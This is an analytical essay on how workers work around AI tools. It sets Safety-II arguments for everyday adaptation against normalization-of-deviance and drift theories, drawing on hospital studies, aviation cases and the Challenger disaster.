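# Workarounds around AI tools: adaptive resilience or normalized deviance?

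## What people do around AI tools at work

People rarely use AI tools at work exactly as the designers or managers expected. A radiologist goes back to the unmarked scan after looking at the software's marked-up version. A doctor starts talking in headings so that a note-taking program will sort the conversation into paragraphs. Others stop reading output they are responsible for, or enter whatever value lets the program continue. Researchers call these practices workarounds, and were studying them in hospitals and offices decades before today's AI tools existed.

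Safety researchers disagree about how to interpret workarounds. One school, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions and holds that everyday adjustments produce it. Research on the normalization of deviance describes the danger that people come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed. Both concern the operator, meaning anyone who uses an AI tool to do a job and is responsible for part of the result, such as a nurse or a software developer.

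### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Work-as-imagined is the job as designers and managers suppose people do it and as written procedures describe it, while work-as-done is how people actually do it. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, the safety researcher Hollnagel (2017) traces both terms to French ergonomics of the 1950s and argues that nobody should expect the two to match perfectly.

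One reason is that whoever writes a procedure assumes that certain working conditions will hold. Hollnagel thinks managers can come close to guaranteeing those conditions only in very regular industries such as chip production, and even there at considerable cost. Another reason is that people who plan somebody else's work, in another place and at an earlier time, get little feedback, and what they do get is late and partly out of date. Tool designers, production planners and accident investigators are all in this position. Someone planning their own day, by contrast, notices quickly when the plan fails and corrects either the plan or the work.

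Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value the two terms because they allow practice and procedure to be compared without declaring one right and the other wrong. Hollnagel advises finding out what shapes the work and managing that, so that variation stays "within acceptable limits". The article offers no method for setting those limits, and setting them is most of the difficulty.

Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, conducted 43 interviews at a public hospital in Brisbane before, during and after the introduction of an AI tool that highlights possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. Beforehand, senior radiologists hoped it would lighten the load on registrars, the doctors still training in the specialty. Afterwards, clinicians described fitting their routines to the tool individually, with little coordinated redesign.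 One consultant held finished reports for a few hours before signing them, in case further AI results came through. Another used the tool only to notice that something was there, then returned to the ordinary scan because the software obscured some details. Some colleagues ignored its prompts, while others found it a handy checklist for complicated cases. The interviews come from a single department and record what people said they did, so they cannot show whether the reports got better or worse.

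The setting partly explains these workarounds. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, points out that hospitals install AI in clinics already running late and on wards short of staff. People working there may not have the time or attention that a tool's design assumes.

AI tools sometimes change what a job consists of. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the steps people took with and without AI. People who used AI for parts of a task kept fairly close to their usual sequence of steps and worked 24.3% faster. Those who handed over whole tasks followed a very different sequence, moved from building things to reviewing and debugging what the AI had drafted, and worked 17.7% slower. The slowdown figure is based on little data, since AI tools appeared in only about a quarter of the human workflows and most workers who used AI did so for parts of a task. It also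 reflects the tools of 2025. The shift towards reviewing is the more useful finding here, because a manager may think a task has gone when someone still has to check the AI's work.

### What counts as a workaround

A widely usable definition of workarounds comes from nursing. In *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) reviewed 58 studies, fewer than a third of which defined the term. They define workarounds as behaviours that "may differ from organisationally prescribed or intended procedures" and that get round or temporarily fix a hindrance in the workflow to reach a goal, or to reach it more easily.

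Two details of the wording matter for AI. The procedure may be "intended" rather than prescribed, so an operator can depart from what a tool's designers had in mind even where nobody has written a rule. The hindrance may be evident or merely perceived, and it may even be a safeguard, a technical or human barrier meant to stop an error from causing harm. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, note that hospitals keep some slow medication procedures on purpose because they can reduce errors. A nurse with too many patients sees the same procedures as a hindrance.

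The information-systems scholar Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, drew on more than 300 articles for a broader account. Alter defines a workaround as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working, which people make to overcome or bypass something that they see as keeping them from a desired level of efficiency, effectiveness or some other goal. The goal may belong to the organization or to the individual. Four things have to be in place first:

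- an existing process, policy or set of practices
- a goal
- something that a person might see as an obstacle
- the ability to think of an alternative and carry it out

Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, summarize the theory as a sequence in which people notice a need, collect possible workarounds, choose one, carry it out and live with the consequences. On this account, a workaround is a decision whose quality depends on what the person knows. Alter adds that workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when the people who devise them do not understand why the existing routine exists.

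In both definitions, a workaround is a practice that departs from the prescribed or intended way of working to get past an obstacle. The definitions agree less on borderline cases, and workarounds need to be distinguished from three related concepts.

Slips are the easiest to distinguish from workarounds because they are unintentional. Mistyping a birth date is a slip, whereas knowingly entering a wrong one to get past a compulsory field is a workaround. Alter explicitly excludes mistakes and inattention from workarounds, and Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, who reviewed 84 papers, found none that counted unintended actions as workarounds.

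Sabotage is intentional, as workarounds are, but it has a different goal. Debono and colleagues screened out malicious violations. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk require a workaround to lead to the same goal as the official route, so they reject an example from earlier research in which an employee deliberately brought computer viruses in to work. Alter's definition is looser, excluding attacks by outsiders but allowing that a workaround by an insider may be fraudulent. The stricter definition is better for questions of safety because it leaves out acts that are obviously unsafe and focuses on how people who are trying to do the job properly can still make it more dangerous.

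The use of an unapproved AI tool is harder to distinguish from a workaround, and researchers mostly do not try. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk count replacing part of an official system with other software as a workaround. Treating the two separately is still useful in practice because they raise different questions. When an employee pastes company documents into a private chatbot account, the first question is whether the tool should be used at all, which is also the subject of surveys of unapproved AI use. A nurse who skips a step in the hospital's own system is using an approved tool, so the question is how people use it.

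Some workarounds combine official and unofficial tools. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is a first-person account of a university project meant to let staff question a spending log through Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The log was heading for more than 35,000 rows a year, too many for the model to take in at once, so the narrator wrote a script that first condensed the data into summary files. Copilot was the tool the project had set out to use, but the script ran outside official governance. The paper calls the result shadow IT, the usual name for unofficial systems, but argues that this one completed the official tool rather than replacing it.

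### Added checks, dropped checks, overrides and altered inputs

Workarounds around AI tools fall into four kinds, according to what the operator changes.

An added check is a test or barrier that the procedure does not contain. It is an informal check if the operator devised it to test the AI's output and no procedure requires it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, draws on earlier research in which workers compared AI output with other tools or sources before relying on it. Such a check is a workaround, even though the operator has obeyed every instruction, because it addresses an obstacle: the output may be wrong and the official process gives no way of finding out. Alter's list of possible changes includes adding steps as well as skipping them.

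A dropped check is a workaround that removes or skips a safeguard in the procedure, or carries it out in a way that defeats its purpose. The last kind is easy to miss. Hospitals scan barcodes to make sure that the right patient gets the right drug. In a 2008 study that Alter cites, Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' identification barcodes stuck to carts, doorjambs and nurses' belt rings. When a nurse scans a copy, the record still looks complete, but it no longer shows that the nurse was next to the patient.

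Something similar can happen when people review AI-written text. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 physicians at a Californian health system about an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Most said their approach was to trust the draft but verify it. Some admitted that they trusted it more than they should. One presumed that the tool had understood Pashto, and a signature based on that presumption gives little assurance that the note is accurate. The interviews don't show how common this is, though several physicians had also come across colleagues' notes with errors left in.

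An override is an operator's decision to act against the AI tool's recommendation. According to the scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, clinicians often override alerts that are frequent and have little relevance. Of the kinds of workaround, overrides fit the definition least well because many procedures permit them. An override departs from the prescribed way of working only where the rules require following the tool. Otherwise, it departs at most from what the tool's designers intended. A doctor who considered an alert and rejected it can leave the same log entry as one who dismissed it without thinking.

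Altered inputs are changes to what the operator feeds the tool, and they range from harmless to plainly false. The AI scribe did not draw on earlier records, so some of the physicians whom Ketchersid and colleagues interviewed recited the patient's history to it before entering the room, and this added nothing untrue to the note.

An older and more troubling example comes from child-welfare agencies in the United States, whose scoring systems predate today's AI tools. An assessment called CANS scored children's needs, and the score affected where a child was placed and how much the foster parents were paid. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes staff who felt forced to manipulate scores because specialist centres had few openings, and who then placed children in homes ill-equipped for them. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) cites earlier findings that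 caseworkers adjusted scores to get foster parents more money, because good homes were scarce and they wanted to keep placements from ending. The motive was often decent, but the data stopped reflecting what the children needed.

A false input can give a correct result. Alter retells a case from the 1980s in which engineering analysts knew that their software miscalculated pipes carrying hot fluids. They knew which false entry would correct for the error, so they entered the temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold. By contrast, Alter cites call-centre staff who damaged the company's customer records by typing dummy data into compulsory fields to reach an insurance quote.

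### One word for opposite things

The word "workaround" hides these differences because people use it for both informal checks and shortcuts, although an informal check adds a safeguard and a shortcut, in the usual sense, removes one. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, list "shortcuts" as another name for workarounds. They observed nurses on 91 shifts, or parts of shifts, at two Australian hospitals with electronic medication systems (not AI), and compared the intended practice with what the nurses did. The official process required two nurses to check certain drugs together at the bedside. Sometimes both signed at the preparation stage and only one went to the patient. The same table of workarounds includes nurses covering a cup of tablets with a second cup so that one patient's medicine would not spill into another's.

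The covered cup shows how entangled the two can be. Nurses needed it only because they were preparing several patients' medicines at once, which the procedure forbade. They had dropped one safeguard and improvised another to compensate. A count of workarounds is therefore almost useless on its own for judging how safe a ward is. Debono and colleagues concluded in a 2013 review that workarounds can "both subvert and augment patient safety".

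### Four constructed cases

The following cases are constructed. They describe no real person or workplace, and each is simple enough to test an argument on.

- **Case A, the pharmacist.** An AI tool suggests medicine doses for children. The pharmacist recalculates every one of them before releasing the medicine, although no procedure asks for this. It is an added check, and an informal one.
- **Case B, the developer.** An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, asks for permission before it acts on the developer's computer. The developer lets the actions through without reading the requests. The approval step is still there, but the developer has emptied it: a dropped check.
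- **Case C, the clerk.** An AI tool will not produce a result until every field has an entry, and the clerk lacks one of the facts. The clerk enters a false value and gets the result. This is an altered input.
- **Case D, the reviewer.** A reviewer answers for a stream of AI outputs and examines only the ones that look odd.

Case D is hard to classify. Examining only the odd items drops a check if the procedure requires the reviewer to examine everything, but adds one if it requires no examination. The reviewer misses the same errors either way, so a label that depends on the procedure cannot determine whether the practice is safe.

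We can't tell these practices apart by the operators' motives either, because all four operators may be conscientious people with too much to do. All four may also go for months without visible harm. This leaves open which practices keep the work safe, which gradually make it less safe, and how anyone could tell before an accident.

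## The case for workarounds as adaptive capacity

Safety-II began as a criticism of how organizations usually manage safety. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) say that organizations mostly respond once something has gone wrong or looks too risky, by finding whatever failed and then repairing it or putting a barrier in front of it. They call this approach Safety-I. Its aim is for as few things as possible to go wrong, whereas Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right.

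In *Safety-III*, the MIT engineer Leveson replies that no industry has ever relied mainly on reacting to accidents. Hospitals, for example, sterilize instruments before anyone catches an infection. The reply is fair, but it disputes only the description of the rival approach, not the argument for Safety-II.

That argument starts with a process that fails once in 10,000 times. It succeeds the other 9,999 times, yet accident reports, databases and safety departments deal almost entirely with the one failure. The figure comes from EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), an earlier version of the argument written for air traffic management, and it fits flying better than medicine. Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate for hospital patients at a few per cent, or up to 10% on some counts. They think the point still holds, because success is far more common than failure and managers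 rarely know how that success happens.

Their explanation is that no procedure covers the whole job, so people adjust what they do to make up the difference. The same adjustments produce both successes and failures, but mostly successes. Managers should therefore study and support adjustment instead of trying to remove it. If this is right, a manager who bans a workaround may remove what kept the work safe.

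### Procedures never cover the whole job

Hollnagel and colleagues call a system intractable when people only partly understand how it works and it changes before anyone can finish describing it. Hospitals are their main example. A clinical guideline on headache or asthma can be fifty or more pages long, and emergency staff who read and applied all of it for every patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force.

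They allow that well-engineered systems, including aviation, need less adjustment. Even in aviation, the gap between procedure and practice can be wide. Dekker's (2003) *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* describes aircraft mechanics who lack the right tools or parts, or who have half an hour to get a plane with many faults ready for its next flight. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the shortages. Dekker also points to work-to-rule disputes, in which employees bring work to a near standstill by doing exactly what the rules require.

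Automation does not close the gap. Hollnagel and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are likely to be the ones that nobody has specified well.

Lee and colleagues describe a university project in which a script condensed a spending log for Microsoft Copilot, a small example of a workaround with a current AI tool. They argue that general-purpose AI models are unfinished by design, so adapting them is part of putting them to work. Much of the labour had nothing to do with software and would not have appeared in any project plan. The narrator had to allay colleagues' unspoken fears of redundancy, and dealt with a manager who publicly questioned the narrator's job title and a senior leader who insisted that the initiative cost nothing and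 go through central approval. At one point bureaucracy held up progress for months, until a senior academic intervened.

The account is limited as evidence because it tells one person's story, drawn from field notes, memory and emails, although the paper has five authors. It describes the colleagues' motives as the narrator perceived them, and it reports no test of whether Copilot's answers were correct. A summary can omit a transaction that somebody later asks about, so a workaround that makes a tool usable does not necessarily make it reliable.

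Critics of Safety-II do not deny that written procedures fall short. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, objects that the idea is old, since specialists in training and task analysis have compared planned with actual work since the 1960s. This objection concerns who deserves credit for the idea, and if anything it strengthens the premise that procedures fall short.

### People make up the difference, with limited means

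According to Hollnagel and colleagues, people make everyday adjustments to create or maintain the conditions they need for the work, to compensate for a lack of time, materials or information, and to avoid conditions they know to be harmful. The hypothetical pharmacist who recalculates every dose fits this description, as does the hypothetical clerk who enters a false value to compensate for missing information. A manager can use the description to understand why both workarounds happen, but not to decide which to worry about.

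They also concede that adjustments are only approximate, because the shortage that forces someone to improvise also limits how well they can do it. They add that the approximation is good enough under most conditions, but the clerk can't tell whether the invented value is close enough without knowing the true one.

The case for adaptation is strongest when conditions move beyond what the designers planned for. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) uses "resilience" to mean the adaptive capacity that lets a system keep functioning when challenged. Every system has a competence envelope, the range of situations it can handle. A brittle system collapses suddenly when events push it past that range, whereas one with graceful extensibility can stretch to handle them. According to a lecture abstract from the IEEE Control Systems Society, all systems regularly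 meet surprises at their limits because resources are finite and conditions keep changing.

People often do the stretching. In lecture slides, Woods (2019) describes some people as an organization's improvised means of catching trouble, and adds that they do this so regularly that their work becomes almost invisible. This helps explain why an informal check can look like wasted effort. If the AI tool suggests the right dose for months, the pharmacist's recalculations change nothing, and a manager looking for savings might cut the time for them. The recalculations are useful mainly in the unusual case that the tool handles badly.

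Workarounds can also reduce adaptive capacity, so Woods's idea does not favour all of them. The hypothetical developer who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them saves time but can no longer notice a dangerous one.

Dekker contrasts two models of how procedures relate to safety. In the first, a procedure represents the safest way to do the job, and safety comes from following it. In the second, a procedure is a resource that cannot cover every situation, so safety comes from skill in judging when and how to adapt it. Dekker prefers the second model but acknowledges that the decision is still hard. Even capable people can stick to a procedure when they should have adapted it, or adapt it and make things worse. After an accident, others will blame them for inflexibility if they followed the procedure and for breaking the rules if they adapted it.

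Dekker's main example is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. When smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot suggested a rapid descent and dumping fuel early. The captain wanted to work through the checklists for smoke and fire and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread and the crew lost control. Dekker does not claim that the co-pilot's plan would have saved the aircraft. The example shows how hard the choice can be. It looks simple only in hindsight, because the crew did not know how bad the fire was, how much time they had, or whether they could land without dumping fuel.

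Operators of AI tools face a version of the same choice. They can fail to adapt by following a wrong recommendation, or make an adaptation that fails by overriding a correct one. How often each happens is an empirical question. Dekker argues that a general instruction cannot fix both problems, because pressure to comply makes people slower to depart from a procedure that no longer fits, and freedom without preparation leads to more bad improvisations.

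Dekker therefore wants organizations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people's judgement. One airline-based proposal, called controlled shedding, is to decide in advance which tasks pilots should drop first when they have too much to do. The hypothetical reviewer who examines only odd-looking AI outputs is already shedding tasks, but without a plan made in advance. Dekker admitted in 2003 that researchers still knew little about how to teach people to adapt well.

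Skill is also useless without the means to exercise it. Leveson sets out what the design of a system has to provide before people can rescue it:

- information that something is wrong
- an accurate picture of the current state, early enough to act on
- some way of intervening

The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami flooded the basement that held the electrical equipment they needed, and they lost both their instruments and their controls. The pharmacist can recalculate a dose because the child's weight and the dosing rule are available. An operator who sees only a score, without reasons or underlying data, has much less information to work with, however conscientious and experienced they are.

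### The same habits behind success and failure

The most contentious premise is that things go right and go wrong in the same way. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that when work ends badly, people have probably done it much the same way many times before without trouble. On this view, many failures come from ordinary variations that happen to combine, so an investigator should first find out how the work usually succeeds.

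Dekker supports part of this argument. Investigators who study only accidents will find that people departed from procedures beforehand, but people may depart from them just as often on days when nothing happens. If so, a broken rule found before an accident explains very little. For the same reason, no one can conclude that the departures were safe.

Leveson finds the premise hard to make sense of. A driver who avoids a collision by braking in time behaves differently from one who fails to brake in time and crashes. The investigator already knows why drivers normally brake, and needs to explain why this driver did not.

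The braking example counts against a sweeping version of the premise, but one of Leveson's own hospital cases supports a more modest one. A nurse did not give a patient a particular medication before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had never mattered. But the work around the nurse had changed, because this surgical procedure was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, the usual handoff between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and everyone thought someone else was responsible.

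So the same practice can succeed for a long time and then fail. Hollnagel and colleagues need only this much, since they accept that simple malfunctions explain some accidents. But the case also counts against their optimistic lesson. An observer who had watched the nurse on earlier days would have recorded a harmless omission, perhaps even a sensible way to save time, and could not have learned from those successes what condition they depended on.

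This is why Leveson thinks that learning from success breeds overconfidence. When no loss occurs, people conclude that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose, which Leveson attributes to a design flaw and to changes in how the operator worked. How much a run of good results can prove is partly a statistical question, but the Therac-25 shows that a good record can coexist with a serious flaw. Similarly, someone who skips a step without harm may conclude that the step is unnecessary.

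Leveson's other objection is that Safety-II doesn't define "going right". Suppose that for a chemical plant it means producing the daily quota, and "going wrong" means releasing toxic chemicals into the surroundings. Output and pollution can both rise, so more success need not mean fewer losses, and organizations often find the success easier to measure. The clerk's false entry produces a result every time, so everything in that office is going right if the measure is the number of completed cases.

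Proponents of Safety-II can partly answer this objection. Hollnagel and colleagues' fuller definition of success requires outcomes to be acceptable as well as intended, and few people would accept a plant meeting its quota by poisoning its neighbours. But this answer depends on someone deciding which outcomes are unacceptable before anyone can count successes. Leveson starts from that decision, defining safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. On the fuller definition, the two sides are closer than their language suggests.

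Advocates have also answered the charge that they look only at success. In *What Safety-II Isn't*, a practitioner who helped develop the approach calls this perhaps the most common misconception and says that Safety-II also covers near misses, accidents and disasters. Hollnagel and colleagues warned in 2015 against confirmation bias and excessive optimism. They wrote that many adverse outcomes arise when shortcuts accumulate while supervision is inadequate or people fail to identify hazards. These warnings predate Leveson's and Cooper's critiques, so they do not answer them directly, but they show that the original argument never supported inferring "this is safe" from "this usually works", even if its slogans encourage that inference.

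### What studies of healthcare workarounds found

Cooper's main criticism is that Safety-II and its close relatives are unproven. Cooper found no published, peer-reviewed evidence that they improve safety or reduce injuries, and called for field experiments to test whether systems with more adaptive capacity are safer. On this view, it is a truism that people succeed far more often than they fail. A process that succeeds 99.9% of the time still fails once in every thousand attempts, and those failures may be the part that matters.

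Cooper offers some evidence against the approach too. Since 1994, the Australian construction industry has used positive performance indicators, which record what firms do to manage safety, but researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and safety outcomes. In deep-sea fishing, skippers who alone decide whether to stop have kept fishing in increasingly marginal conditions. Fatal incident rates halve where formal safety structures are in place.

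Cooper calls the skippers' behaviour this philosophy in its pure form. That is a stretch, since Hollnagel and colleagues ask organizations to anticipate trouble and not to put efficiency too far ahead of thoroughness. The comparison better supports a narrower claim, that discretion can be deadly when the person exercising it is also under pressure to produce. Many people who work with AI tools are under that pressure. Cooper's article is openly a position paper, and a lack of proof that an approach helps doesn't show that it fails. Still, the missing proof is a serious gap for a theory that regulators and companies have already taken up.

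A later review shows more clearly what workarounds look like, though it does not fill that gap. In *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?*, Clark, Lawton and colleagues (2024) searched for studies of staff working around written safety rules. They narrowed more than 10,000 records to 27 papers covering 21 standards. More than half of the papers concerned rules about medicines, and two-thirds reported workarounds by nurses. None of this was about AI tools in particular.

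Organizational causes appeared in 25 of the 27 papers, or 93%. Staff lacked time, training or equipment, or faced conflicting rules. In one hospital in Malawi, instead of the antibiotics in the policy, doctors chose ones that nurses could realistically give to the number of patients they had. The finding supports the Safety-II view that people usually work around rules because of the conditions they face. The percentage is less striking than it looks, though, because the category is broad, ranging from workload to leadership and ambiguous policies. Most papers gave several causes, and more than half included individual ones such as fatigue or personal preference.

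Some of the workarounds clearly added protection, such as nurses labelling intravenous lines when no policy required it. Others show that a safeguard can also create risk. A second check on an injectable medicine may catch an error, but it can make the patient less safe if it delays treatment. The same applies to informal checks, including the pharmacist's.

Clark and colleagues report that workarounds seemed to benefit patients more often than they harmed them. The margin is narrow: six papers described benefits, four described harms and another four were neutral. The picture for safety itself is less favourable:

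| What the papers reported about safety | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Workarounds were unsafe | 9 |
| Workarounds had both good and bad effects on safety | 8 |
| Workarounds led to no error or harm | 6 |

No group of papers reported only a gain in safety. More often, the benefits were care that was faster, more efficient or more attentive to the patient. Clark and colleagues list one interview study both among the six that found benefits for patients and among the nine that described workarounds as unsafe. A nurse in that study felt that using the electronic record got in the way of being present with patients, and broke the record-keeping protocol to put them first. Leveson's complaint about "going right" is substantive, because the same act can go right as personal care and wrong as record-keeping.

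The review covers what people thought the workarounds achieved, and does not compare how patients fared with and without them. Clark and colleagues also accepted only papers that took a Safety-II perspective, so the review is a poor test of whether that perspective is correct. If this selection had any effect, it should have favoured workarounds, yet nine of the papers described workarounds as unsafe. That is a good reason not to presume that a workaround is benign. Clark and colleagues describe the findings on safety as equivocal.

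### Supporting adjustment and restricting it

Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". They reason that successes and failures both depend on variability, so removing the variability would remove the successes too. This does not follow, because a constraint can block a dangerous variation while leaving most useful ones alone.

Leveson gives the example of the rule that pilots keep the cockpit door locked. The rule keeps out attackers, but it also allowed a Germanwings co-pilot to lock out the captain and fly the aircraft into a mountain. Airlines kept the locks, and crews now have override codes. The rule was still worth having despite this harm. The same could be true of a rule that stops an AI agent from deleting files until a second person agrees, even though it would sometimes frustrate a competent developer with a good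 reason to hurry.

The strong conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, and they accept that people can handle most adverse events by familiar methods. Their practical recommendations are modest. They want managers to watch ordinary work, pay attention to small, frequent events as well as rare, severe ones, and give staff time to discuss what they have learned.

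None of the criticism refutes the premise that procedures are incomplete and people have to adjust. Leveson agrees that people usually vary their performance for very good reasons, and says that engineers keep people in automated systems for their ability to respond to the unexpected. The criticism doesn't refute the claim that the same practice can lead to success or failure either, but that claim doesn't support the idea that frequent success makes a practice safe.

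Even the modest recommendations depend on people being willing to talk about their workarounds. Of the 27 papers that Clark and colleagues reviewed, 12 described workarounds as a source of learning for the organization, provided it knew about them. But staff have reasons to keep quiet, because working outside a standard can put them at professional risk. Managers may also prefer not to ask. Clark and colleagues note a concern that when frontline staff keep coping, managers can avoid inconvenient truths and shift the blame for failures onto those staff. For example, a hospital may praise its nurses' resilience while putting off hiring more nurses.

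When staff are working around an AI tool, the Safety-II argument gives their manager a good reason not to forbid the workaround before finding out what obstacle led to it. The argument is much less helpful for deciding whether the workaround should continue. Leveson would decide that by asking what hazards the workaround could create, including any that have not yet caused harm.

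## The case for workarounds as normalized deviance

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a famous illustration of Leveson's warning that success breeds overconfidence. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Vaughan developed the concept of normalization of deviance while studying the accident. Many people now use the term for workers who cut corners until something goes wrong, but Vaughan's account concerns engineers who followed their procedures, so applying it to workarounds takes some care.

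### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On Challenger's last flight they failed, and hot gas burned through the wall of a booster. A presidential commission found that NASA had been flying with O-ring damage for years, and its report implied that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules.

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls starting from the same view and treating the case as an example of organizational misconduct. The archive, which held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, led to a different explanation. Before launch after launch, NASA had gone through the same steps:

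1. Engineers found a sign of potential danger, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. They officially acknowledged it.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

The weakness lay in the third step, where engineers compared each new finding with what they had accepted the time before, although the original design allowed for no O-ring damage. The first of these decisions came in 1981. According to Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, the engineers found unexpected damage, thought they had identified and fixed the cause, and saw none on the next flight. Their decision set a numerical standard, and the successful flight turned it into a precedent. Over the following years they accepted more and more damage, while increasingly sophisticated tests seemed to confirm that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed.

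Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, because the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck. The analysis made the mistake harder to spot. Most people can see the flaw in assuming that something is safe because it worked last time, but the same assumption looks like good engineering when tests seem to explain why it worked.

Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody stopped the process. The repeated decisions created a shared belief that the boosters were safe enough. Tight budgets and schedules had made compromises between cost, time and safety routine. Finally, the division of labour and reporting lines kept safety information from those who could act on it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the damage, but few could see how serious it was. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued all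 day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the discussion had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out.

The same pattern shaped the final decision. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, recommended against flying in the cold forecast for the morning. They proposed a minimum temperature of 53°F, but some of their own hurriedly prepared charts contradicted it, and NASA managers challenged the analysis. The Thiokol group broke off to talk privately, and four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When NASA managers asked whether anybody had more to say, nobody spoke. The 34 participants were in three places and could not see each other. The Thiokol engineers could not tell how many people elsewhere agreed with them, and those people did not know the engineers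 still objected.

### Conformity rather than rule-breaking

Vaughan tested the misconduct theory by examining the three most controversial supposed rule violations, and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. For example, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after that review. Members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore".

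Vaughan concludes that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster", so the theory's name is slightly misleading. At first, the hardware deviated from what the engineers had predicted. The standard for judging it then shifted, and outsiders described the people as deviant only afterwards.

Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, disliked this explanation and told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is partly fair, since four identifiable managers did overrule their engineers that night. But the other NASA and Thiokol people who read Vaughan's draft offered mostly minor factual corrections.

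The Challenger decisions followed procedure, so they were not workarounds. Checks on AI tools can also weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the hypothetical reviewer's employer requires a check of every AI output. After a few quiet months, managers meet and agree that checking half is enough, and a few months later they agree that a fifth is enough. The reviewer would then catch fewer errors, but an organization that watches only for rule-breaking would miss this, because an auditor would find full compliance throughout.

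### From engineering decisions to frontline shortcuts

Later writers extended the idea from official decisions to everyday shortcuts. In *The Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare Delivery*, Banja (2010) applied it to staff who violate standards of practice and argued that even flagrant violations can persist for years. In *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, Geraghty notes that the concept isn't about rule-breaking as such, but illustrates it with skipped checklists and silenced alarms, where each shortcut makes the next one easier.

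Others have stretched the concept further. One essay, *normalization of deviance*, includes a teacher who sets a deadline and then lets everyone hand in the work late. Another, *Normalization of deviance*, describes a software company that loses perhaps half its new employees within a year and regards this as normal. Vaughan encouraged this wider use. The 2004 article suggests that the concept may explain how social work agencies come to accept evidence of abuse in foster families, and calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change". If so, a manager who finds it in a workplace cannot conclude from that alone that anything there is dangerous. Nurses who label intravenous lines when no policy requires it may also have made a departure normal.

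Normalized deviance in healthcare differs from the original case at NASA, which revised its official limit through signed decisions as its practice changed. When a nurse scans a copied barcode, the practice departs from a written rule that stays the same. An investigator would find NASA's changes in the minutes of meetings, but would have to watch nurses work to find the barcode workaround. Stricter enforcement might stop the nurse, but it would have changed nothing at NASA because the official limit already allowed the practice.

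NASA's engineers also had physical evidence of a problem, because they examined damaged O-rings after flights. The nurse who scans a copied barcode and still gives the right drug has no such evidence, and neither does the hypothetical developer who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them. Both know only that they haven't noticed any harm.

The stretched version still explains something if it means specifically that people saw a warning sign, judged it tolerable, and used that judgement as the baseline for the next one. Suppose the developer notices that the agent has deleted the wrong file, restores it from a backup, and decides that such deletions don't matter much because backups exist. A month later, the developer treats a bigger deletion as more of the same. This is close to the Challenger sequence, including the misplaced confidence in a backup. If the developer never looks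 at what the agent does, habit or fatigue explains the behaviour just as well, and calling it "normalized deviance" adds little except alarm.

### Other theories of drift

Several related theories describe drift, in which everyday practice moves towards the limit of safe operation in steps that each look small. They differ on what causes it.

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organization goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs, employees look for easier ways to do the job, and together these pressures move practice towards the accident boundary. This can happen without anyone misreading a warning or redefining a standard, so the hypothetical clerk who enters false values to save an hour fits this model better than Vaughan's.

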